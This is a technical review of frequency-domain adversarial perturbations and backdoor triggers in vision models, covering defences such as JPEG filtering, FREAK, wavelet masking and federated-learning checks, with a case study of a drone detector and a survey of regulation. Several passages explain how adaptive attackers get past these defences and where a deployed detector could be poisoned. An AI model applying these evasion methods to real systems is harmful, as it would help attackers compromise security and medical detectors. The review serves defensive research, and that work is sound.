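JPEG compression rounds the highest frequencies most coarsely, so it can erase a faint, fine perturbation while leaving the picture almost unchanged. A low-pass filter has a similar effect because it weakens all fine patterns. Both can stop an attacker who computes a perturbation for the unprocessed image, because the model never receives the detail the perturbation depends on.

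Rounding also hinders attackers who know about the compression. With a step size of 12, every coefficient between −6 and 6 is rounded to 0. Raising a coefficient from 2 to 3 therefore changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the coefficient. An adaptive attacker gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which applies the rounding when calculating the model's output but ignores it when calculating the gradient. If a larger coefficient would increase the model's error, the attacker keeps raising it until it passes 6 and is rounded to 12.

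Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested FD-JPEG, a defence based on JPEG compression, in front of an adversarially trained detector that finds people in photographs. FD-JPEG lowered the detector's average precision from 96.0 to 89.9 on clean images. On images with faint perturbations from two attacks, precision fell from 93.3 to 84.4 and from 94.4 to 84.2.

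Attackers can also avoid the frequencies that a filter removes, as Guo and colleagues did with perturbations that survived JPEG compression. Scaling or compression can even make a previously ineffective perturbation work. Shrinking an image can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one, and rounding during compression can enlarge a small change to a full quantisation step.

### Filtering out a backdoor trigger

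To defend against frequency-domain backdoors, including their own, Hammoud and Ghanem proposed compressing the image as a JPEG or passing it through an autoencoder, which reduces the image to a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds it. *Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) compared these defences with several filters on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for FTrojan, which changes a few middle and high frequencies, and FIBA, which changes low ones.

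| Processing | Accuracy, FTrojan model | FTrojan success | Accuracy, FIBA model | FIBA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 0% | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Autoencoder | 82.1% | 0% | 82.3% | 71.4% |
| 3×3 Gaussian blur | 64.0% | 0% | 65.1% | 92.9% |
| High-pass filter | 33.8% | 85.7% | 31.3% | 14.3% |
| Rebuilding sensitive frequencies | 91.1% | 0.9% | 90.0% | 14.6% |

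JPEG compression and the autoencoder stopped FTrojan but lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. They also stopped Hammoud and Ghanem's own attack. Neither stopped FIBA, whose trigger lies in the frequencies that JPEG stores most accurately. A high-pass filter largely removed FIBA's trigger but made the classifier nearly useless. Choosing a filter therefore requires knowing roughly which frequencies contain the trigger. The attack success rates for JPEG, the autoencoder and the filters are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/14, so the tests may have used as few as 14 triggered images.

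The defence in the last row of the table adapts to the image. It finds the frequencies that most affect the model's prediction, sets the top quarter of them to zero, and uses a trained network to fill in the missing amplitudes. It had the best balance of accuracy and protection on CIFAR-10, but Hammoud and colleagues report a large drop in performance on ImageNet.

Hammoud and Ghanem also showed how to defeat their own defences. If the attacker includes compressed or autoencoded copies of the poisoned images in the training data, the model learns to recognise what remains of the trigger after processing. The attack then succeeded more than 80% of the time, even at compression levels that lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points.

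This adaptation makes the backdoor harder to plant, so the defence can force an attacker to poison more images. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, training on compressed copies lowered the attack's success rate on unprocessed images from 72% to 18%, but the success rate was 96% when 1% was poisoned.

### What filtering costs

A filter that removes a trigger also removes useful detail at the same frequency. Wang and colleagues, who designed FTrojan, tested filters on the training images. A 3×3 Gaussian filter reduced the attack's success rate to 26% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on traffic signs. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 17.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 6.4 on traffic signs, probably because signs have bold, simple shapes. BM3D, a more selective denoising method, brought the success rate below 20% on both datasets and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Wang and colleagues see a fundamental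 trade-off between stopping the attack and preserving accuracy, although the BM3D result suggests that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the filter.

The accuracy lost to filtering also depends on image size. A filter that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels. In a 32-pixel image, these stripes repeat 8 times across the width, which is coarse enough to represent an animal's legs. In a 224-pixel photograph they repeat 56 times, at the upper end of the frequency band that people need to recognise objects. The heavy losses on CIFAR-10 therefore probably overstate how much the same filter would reduce accuracy on larger photographs.

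Filtering can harm camouflaged object detectors more, because many of them look for the object in fine texture. In the earlier example of a moth with neighbouring pixels of 52 and 54 on bark with 50 and 56, averaging each pair gives 53 for both, so the moth can no longer be distinguished from the bark. Retraining the detector on filtered images cannot restore this difference, but it can teach the detector to use other cues, such as outlines, where they exist. The detectors' lower scores on blurred images in COD10K-C also suggest that losing fine texture harms them.

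### FTrojan against standard backdoor defences

Many backdoor defences assume that the trigger is a small patch, but FTrojan spreads its trigger over the whole image. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign any image to a given class. It flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change, indicated by a score above 2. The models that Wang and colleagues backdoored with FTrojan scored 1.85 on CIFAR-10 and 1.62 on traffic signs, so both passed.

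Februus finds the region that most influences the prediction, removes it, and fills the gap with generated content. On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 10.6%, about the level of guessing, and the trigger still worked 76.7% of the time. NAD fine-tunes the model with guidance from a copy trained on a small set of clean data. It left the attack's success rate at 99.4%.

STRIP, which overlays other images on the input, caught 22.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 11.0% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught 2.0% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 4.1% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random. STRIP relies on the trigger still working after the overlay, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlay changes the spectrum so much that the trigger stops working.

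Wang and colleagues also looked for the trigger by applying three general outlier detectors to the images' frequency coefficients. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, only 5% to 6% of the images ranked as most unusual were poisoned, about what random selection would give.

The trigger may have been lost among the many coefficients that vary naturally. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coefficients, and FTrojan changes four of them. Suppose the coefficients are independent and normally distributed, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger moves each of the four by 3. The sum of the squared coefficients then rises by 36 on average, but its standard deviation across clean images is about 78, so it would not expose the trigger. A defender who knew which four coefficients to check could find the trigger easily.

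### FREAK: asking which frequencies the model uses

Zeng and colleagues' detector, described earlier, learned to recognise suspicious spectra from examples of altered images. FREAK, the method in *Don't FREAK Out*, uses the backdoored model itself to find the relevant frequencies. For each image, it calculates

gradient = ∂(score of the predicted class) / ∂|F(x)|,

where |F(x)| is the set of Fourier amplitudes. It marks the 5,000 frequencies with the highest values and adds up the marks in small regions of the spectrum. It then compares their distribution with the average for 32 clean images. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the marks would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Another 128 clean images show how large this distance normally is, and FREAK flags an image whose distance is unusual.

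Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images for each attack.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.39% |
| Sensitivity map | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | 2.34% | 1.95% |

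FREAK is less reliable against FIBA than against FTrojan because FIBA's trigger uses low frequencies that a clean network also relies on. Raising FREAK's threshold widens the gap. It still caught every FTrojan image, with a false alarm rate of 1.17%, but only 65% of FIBA images, with a rate of 1.25%. FREAK hardly detects Blend or the slight image warping used by WaNet, so a defender still needs other methods.

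The gradient covers only amplitudes, which could be a weakness against DUBA. DUBA initially puts its trigger in the phases, although its later blending step also changes some amplitudes. An attacker who controls the training could also penalise unusual sensitivity while planting the backdoor. Hammoud and colleagues report no test of either case.

### Two poisoned images in 50,000

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when poisoned images are rare. Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. Suppose a detector with that catch rate also wrongly flags 1.5% of clean images. If a defender ran it on 50,000 training images of which two were poisoned, as in WPDA's attack on CIFAR-10, it would flag about 750 clean images and at most two poisoned ones.

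If 2 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, the detector flags on average 0.985 · 2 = 1.97 poisoned images and 0.015 · 49,998 ≈ 750 clean ones, so about one flagged image in 380 is poisoned. If 2,500 were poisoned, the same detector would flag about 2,460 of them and 710 clean ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged images would be poisoned.

A defender also can't tell from the number of alarms whether an attack has taken place, because a clean dataset would produce about 750 too, and chance would commonly shift this number by about 27. At FREAK's false alarm rate for the FIBA model, 5.31%, there would be about 2,650 false alarms.

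How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Discarding all 752 would remove only 1.5% of the training data, probably including both poisoned images. Inspecting them by hand takes longer. A deployed system that rejects flagged images would turn away 15 of every 1,000 legitimate ones at a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

### Masking adversarial patches with wavelets

Zhang and colleagues designed Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) to defend against attacks that someone could print and carry, such as a patch on a T-shirt that hides the wearer from a person detector. These attacks don't need to be faint, and their patterns are too bold for ordinary denoising to remove. ASD uses a wavelet transform to locate the patterns' strong local contrast.

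ASD converts the image to greyscale and applies up to three levels of the Haar transform. At each position, it combines the three detail coefficients into a single strength,

strength = √(horizontal² + vertical² + diagonal²),

and averages this over a 3×3 neighbourhood. It marks the position as suspicious if the average exceeds 0.17 at the first level, on a scale where white is 1. The threshold doubles at each further level because the transform also doubles the brightness scale. ASD then blurs the marked areas and runs an adversarially trained detector on the result.

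At the first level, stripes one pixel wide exceed the threshold if they differ by more than about 43 of 255 grey levels, whereas an isolated edge needs a difference of about 130 because averaging weakens it. ASD will therefore also blur some ordinary striped shirts. Zhang and colleagues consider this harmless because a detector doesn't need the pattern on people's clothes to find them. A coarse mask could blur a distant person entirely, so ASD runs the detector four times per image, with zero, one, two and three wavelet levels, and merges the detections.

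In the main test, the attacker knew the complete model, including the defence. AdvPatch and AdvTshirt cover part of the body, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover all the clothing. The table gives average precision for finding people, and every row uses the same adversarially trained detector.

| Added defence | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Average of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
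| None | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 | 33.4 |
| FD-JPEG | 89.9 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 39.2 | 31.4 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| ASD | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 | 68.7 |

ASD beats the best earlier defence, the trained patch detector NAPGuard, by 21.73 points on average. The lead falls to 14.47 points when the average includes the two faint perturbations, which the adversarially trained detector already resists without ASD. With other detectors, the lead is 21.78 points for FCOS and 10.15 for YOLOv8. ASD is weakest against AdvCaT, which uses only four camouflage colours and so produces less of the contrast that ASD detects with wavelets.

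Wavelet masking needs adversarial training to defend against low-contrast patches. When Zhang and colleagues limited a patch's contrast to keep it below the threshold, an ordinary detector with ASD scored 58.8, while an adversarially trained one scored 92.7. The two parts complement each other because a patch usually needs strong contrast to fool an adversarially trained detector, and strong contrast makes the patch easier to mask.

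The theoretical argument for this combination has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that changing each pixel by at most ε changes a detail coefficient at level i by at most 2ⁱ · ε. They infer that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small can make only small changes to the pixels, but this is the converse and does not follow from the proof. Evenly darkening a whole shirt by 100 grey levels leaves the detail coefficients inside it at zero. A red and green pattern whose colours have the same greyscale value would also escape the mask. One of the adaptive attacks penalises large coefficients and could in principle find such patterns, but Zhang and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight. The experiments are still better evidence for ASD than the proof is.

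### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification tries to remove a perturbation without knowing its frequency. It adds random noise to the image until the noise masks the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in small steps. The model fills in plausible detail that may differ from the original photograph.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) introduces FreqPure, which limits these differences by keeping low-frequency information from the input. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses the same step and writes the amplitude part as

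A_new = H(A_input) + (1 − H)(A_generated),

where H keeps only the low frequencies. The low-frequency phases may move only slightly from those of the input, while the diffusion model supplies the high frequencies. MANI-Pure also adapts the added noise to the strength of the image's frequencies, so that it suppresses the perturbation more selectively.

Both methods assume that perturbations affect low-frequency amplitudes least. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary pixel-space attacks, because a photograph's low-frequency coefficients are usually much larger than the changes to them. An adaptive attacker could concentrate the perturbation in the low frequencies, and FreqPure would then copy much of it into the purified image. A FIBA trigger would probably survive for the same reason. Purification may also work poorly for camouflaged object detection, because the diffusion model could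 replace the moth's real texture with one that matches the bark.

An adaptive attacker can target high frequencies too. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) designs perturbations that protect personal pictures from people who want to train an image generator on them. These people may purify the pictures first, so the method attacks the purifier. It increases the high frequencies in the purifier's output, where purification has less control, which produces a regular grid pattern. An attacker could try the same approach against a purifier that guards a classifier.

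### Checking model updates in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the images, so it can't check them for triggers, but it can compare the updated weights.

*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues) applies the DCT to each participant's weights and keeps only the low-frequency coefficients. A clustering algorithm groups participants whose coefficients point in similar directions, and the server averages only the largest group's weights. This requires that fewer than half the participants are malicious. Fereidooni and colleagues report that FreqFed mitigates both backdoors and attacks meant to ruin the model, with a negligible effect on normal performance, in tasks from image classification to speaker verification.

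Frequency has a less natural meaning for a model's weights than for an image, because the order of neurons in a layer is largely arbitrary. Swapping neurons along with their connections changes the DCT of the weights but not the model's output. Participants' weights can still be compared because everyone starts from the same shared model and keeps its neuron order.

Huang and Yang (2026) argue in *TASER* that FreqFed offers no significant improvement over FLAME, a method that clusters the updates directly, because the DCT preserves distances and angles. This argument holds only if the server keeps all the coefficients. Discarding the high frequencies changes the comparison between updates but does not necessarily improve it. For example, if an attacker changes four neighbouring weights by +1, −1, +1 and −1, 85% of the change's energy is in the highest-frequency of the four DCT coefficients,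 which a low-pass filter would discard.

TASER is designed for swarms of drones that train a model together without a central server. Each drone transforms the gradients from several batches of its own data and scores every frequency:

score = Σ g² + |Σ g|.

Here g is the coefficient from one batch, and the sums run over all batches. Coefficients of 2 and 2 score 8 + 4 = 12, while 2 and −2 score 8 + 0 = 8, so the score favours frequencies on which the batches agree. The drone requests only the highest-scoring frequencies from its neighbours and builds its update from them, without having to decide which neighbours are malicious.

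Huang and Yang observed that malicious updates made to resemble honest ones had their energy concentrated in the middle frequencies. If this holds generally, FreqFed may discard some of the best evidence of an attack. They report that TASER keeps the attack success rate below 20% and the loss of accuracy under 5%, including against attacks that evade outlier detection. At a success rate close to 20%, the backdoor would still work on nearly one in five triggered inputs. An attacker who knows the scoring rule could also try to place the backdoor in frequencies that honest drones are likely to request.

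## What are the consequences for the security of deployed vision systems?

Frequency-domain attacks mainly threaten vision systems that accept image files, training data or model weights from outsiders. They are much harder to carry out through a camera because distance, blur and compression remove fine patterns before the model receives the image. The drone detector YOLO-FEDER FusionNet is a useful example because it relies on outside data and models and contains FEDER, one of the camouflage detectors described above.

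### A drone detector with a camouflage branch

Ordinary object detectors find drones easily against a clear sky but often miss them in front of trees, where rotor arms look like branches. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2025) addresses this by combining the object detector YOLO with FEDER. Both networks process the same 640×640 image, attention modules merge their features, and a final stage draws boxes around the drones. The best version uses FEDER's feature maps from just after the wavelet step instead of its finished mask.

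The camouflage branch helped most against complex backgrounds. In a test set with many trees, YOLOv5 alone missed 44.0% of drones, while an early combined version trained on the same data missed 13.9%. In a set with mostly buildings, they missed 19.9% and 20.5%, respectively. FEDER adds 44.1 million parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency. With a newer YOLOv8 backbone, the combined detector missed between 8.2% and 19.2% of drones, depending on the test.

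Lenhard and colleagues used each drone's known position to crop the images. A deployed system has to search the whole scene, so it may miss more drones. Their experiments compare training data, features and backbones but include no deliberate attacks. The weaknesses below are therefore inferred from the detector's design and from attacks on other models.

### Where an attacker could intervene

| Stage | Who could intervene | Access needed | Attack that fits |
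|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or scraped data | A dataset's host or contributor | Some training images, perhaps with labels | Frequency backdoor |
| Downloaded weights | The supplier, or someone who swaps the file | Control of training or of the file | Backdoor in the weights |
| Compression and resizing | An insider or network intruder | The video stream or processing code | Digital perturbation or trigger |
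| Live camera | The drone's operator | The drone's appearance | Printed patch or pattern |

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to control both training data and test data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For a drone detector, the attacker would have to plant the trigger during training and later get it in front of the camera or into the video stream.

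FusionNet's training set has 131,238 images from a game engine and 5,200 photographs from a public dataset. Poisoning 1% of the total would take about 1,364 images. An attacker who could alter only the photographs would have to poison 26% of them to reach that number. Several classifier backdoors work at rates of 1% or less, but the rate needed for a detector like this is unknown. Training also crops images, pastes several together and changes their colours, which could disrupt a trigger computed over a whole photograph.

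An attacker could also supply a 3D drone model with a trigger pattern on its surface. The game engine would then render the trigger at many distances and angles, much as it would appear on camera. However, the software draws the correct boxes automatically, so the attacker would not control the labels. Backdoor attacks without label control typically need more poisoned images, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

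Downloaded weights may already contain a backdoor, and some backdoors survive when the user fine-tunes only the last few layers. Even clean public weights give an attacker a good surrogate model. The attacks on camouflage detectors described above transferred best between detectors with the same backbone, and FusionNet's version of FEDER uses a Res2Net-50 backbone.

An intruder who can alter the video stream could replay old footage of an empty sky. Adding a faint perturbation to the live video instead has the advantage that a guard watching it sees nothing wrong except the missing alarm. The perturbation reaches the detector intact if the intruder inserts it after compression and resizing.

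### What survives the trip through a camera

A pattern on a drone reaches the detector only if the camera can record it. Suppose a drone 35 cm wide spans 44 pixels. Each pixel then covers about 8 mm, so the finest stripes the camera can record repeat about every 16 mm. At twice the distance, the drone spans 22 pixels and the limit is about 32 mm.

Blur weakens patterns well above this limit. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every T pixels by

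exp(−2π²σ²/T²).

The table gives the remaining contrast for σ = 1, a fairly mild blur.

| Stripes on the drone repeat every | Drone 44 pixels wide | Drone 22 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 16 mm | 0.7% | 0% |
| 32 mm | 29% | 0.7% |
| 64 mm | 73% | 29% |
| 128 mm | 93% | 73% |

Only coarse stripes survive at both distances, and the widest ones repeat fewer than three times across the drone. Shrinking a 1080×1080 crop to the detector's 640×640 input removes more detail, and the finest pattern left repeats every 3.4 pixels of the crop. Video compression and the camera's interpolation of colours can remove still more, which would particularly hinder a trigger made of fine colour patterns, like FTrojan's.

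The drone also covers very little of the picture. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' tests, correctly detected drones averaged about 44 by 22 pixels, at most 0.23% of the detector's input. A perturbation of 2 grey levels over the whole image has as much energy as one of about 41 levels confined to that area. An attacker who can only paint the drone therefore needs a bold pattern, although they can concentrate it on the object being detected.

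Designers of physical attacks allow for changing conditions with a method called expectation over transformation. They look for the perturbation δ that maximises

average over t of J(t(x + δ)),

where J is the model's error and each t is a random combination of conditions such as distance, angle and lighting. A fine pattern that works at one distance but disappears at the others contributes little to this average, so the search tends to favour coarse, high-contrast patterns. Vassilev and colleagues describe several successful physical attacks of this bold kind, including printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier.

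The measurements of frequency triggers and perturbations in earlier sections come from altered image files, so they cover only the later part of this path. In those tests, low-frequency triggers mostly survived compression and other processing, while higher-frequency ones mostly did not. A very slight blur, which a camera lens could easily add, stopped most of FRA-Attack's perturbations. None of these tests included printing, viewing distance or a real lens, so triggers and perturbations would probably survive less often in a physical attack.

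### How much harm a failure could do

Content moderation and authenticity checks are the most exposed uses, because the attacker supplies the image file. They can perturb an image, upload it, and try again if it fails. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which may be practical against an online service but hardly when each query means flying a drone past a camera. Platforms often resize and recompress uploads, so low-frequency changes have the best chance of working. A single wrong decision may be easy to reverse on appeal, but one method could work on thousands of images, and a fake picture that passes as real can spread before anyone corrects the mistake.

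A single missed drone or intruder can do serious harm, but a surveillance system has many chances to detect it. If the detector missed 19.2% of frames independently, it would miss five in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Real misses are not independent, because the drone may stay in front of the same trees, and a pattern painted on it appears in every frame.

False alarms can be harmful too, since guards may start to ignore a system that often raises them. Lenhard and colleagues found that many false detections were small and clustered around reflections, irregular textures and fine background structures. Ignoring objects smaller than 16×16 pixels reduced the share of false detections from 25.8% to 6.7% in one version. But they also excluded drones below that size from the test, so the result does not show how many distant drones a deployed filter would miss.

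Polyps are growths in the bowel that often resemble the surrounding lining, and missing one can delay a cancer diagnosis. To make a detector miss polyps, an attacker would need access to the hospital's video system or to the model's training. The doctor also watches the same video as the detector. Tampering with the training data or weights is the more plausible route, given FIBA's results on medical images. Blur and compression probably cause more missed polyps than attacks do, because they occur without anyone intending harm.

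### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the real-world evasion and poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involves a frequency-domain attack, and most of the attackers used much simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity verification service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks using masks, deepfakes, or pictures or videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, one man later used wigs to pass the checks with fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

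The closest case to a frequency-domain attack involves a commercial detector that identifies phishing web pages by analysing their images. Researchers examined 4,600 pages for which the detector's output was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing a perturbation. Blurring removes high frequencies, but it requires no knowledge of the model or its spectrum.

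The real poisoning cases in the taxonomy targeted a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, all of which kept learning from new data after release. An image model is open to the same kind of attack if it retrains on user uploads, but not if its owner trains it once and then freezes it.

These cases suggest that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, as long as those methods work. The cases are weaker evidence that nobody uses frequency-domain attacks, because the taxonomy dates from March 2025 and gives only prominent examples. A system's owner could also miss a faint trigger and treat its effect as an ordinary error.

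### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate category for frequency-domain attacks, but its general advice still applies because a frequency perturbation is an evasion attack and a frequency trigger is a form of backdoor poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most backdoor defences were designed for CNN classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. These defences may not protect FusionNet, which is an object detector, or work against triggers like FIBA's, which add a different pattern to each image.

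Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and covers both data poisoning and adversarial examples. A July 2026 amendment postponed these requirements. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

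Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A vulnerable detector sold to a private company in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without having to meet Article 15.

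The 2028 date would probably apply to a polyp detector sold as part of a medical device. A drone detector might count as high-risk if it protects critical infrastructure or is used by the police, depending on its exact function. Legal 500 does not list content moderation among the high-risk areas, although it is the use that attackers can access most easily.

The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The same drone detector could therefore be exempt at an army base and subject to the Act at an airport. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, so the status of some civil drone detectors may be uncertain. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that research and prototyping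 before release are also exempt.

The technical standards for Article 15 are still to come. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks. They also distinguish deliberate attacks from natural changes in the input. A standard would need to require tests for both, because a detector that works in fog and noise may still fail under a perturbation computed to fool it.

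### Checks worth making

The first check is where the data and weights came from. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls and records of provenance and integrity. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether anyone has changed the file since its publisher released the hash, but neither a hash nor scanning can prove that the original was clean. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack. For FusionNet, the owner should record the source of every photograph, 3D model and weight file, and keep a separate test set recorded with their own cameras.

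Testing in both pixel and frequency space can find weaknesses that testing in only one would miss. A visible sticker is easier to describe in pixels, while a faint repeated wave may be obvious only in a spectrum. Testers could add patterns of equal energy to one frequency band at a time and compare FusionNet's misses with those of a YOLO detector trained on the same data. This would show whether the FEDER branch creates a new weakness or removes an old one. They should repeat the test after applying the camera's actual compression and resizing, which can weaken or strengthen a perturbation.

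The evaluation also has to include adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one, and earlier work that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. For FusionNet, an adaptive attacker would compute the perturbation through the cropping, compression and resizing steps and both branches together. They would also exploit any size filter. If the system ignores boxes smaller than 16×16 pixels, the attacker only has to make the detector draw a box below that size, rather than hide the drone completely.
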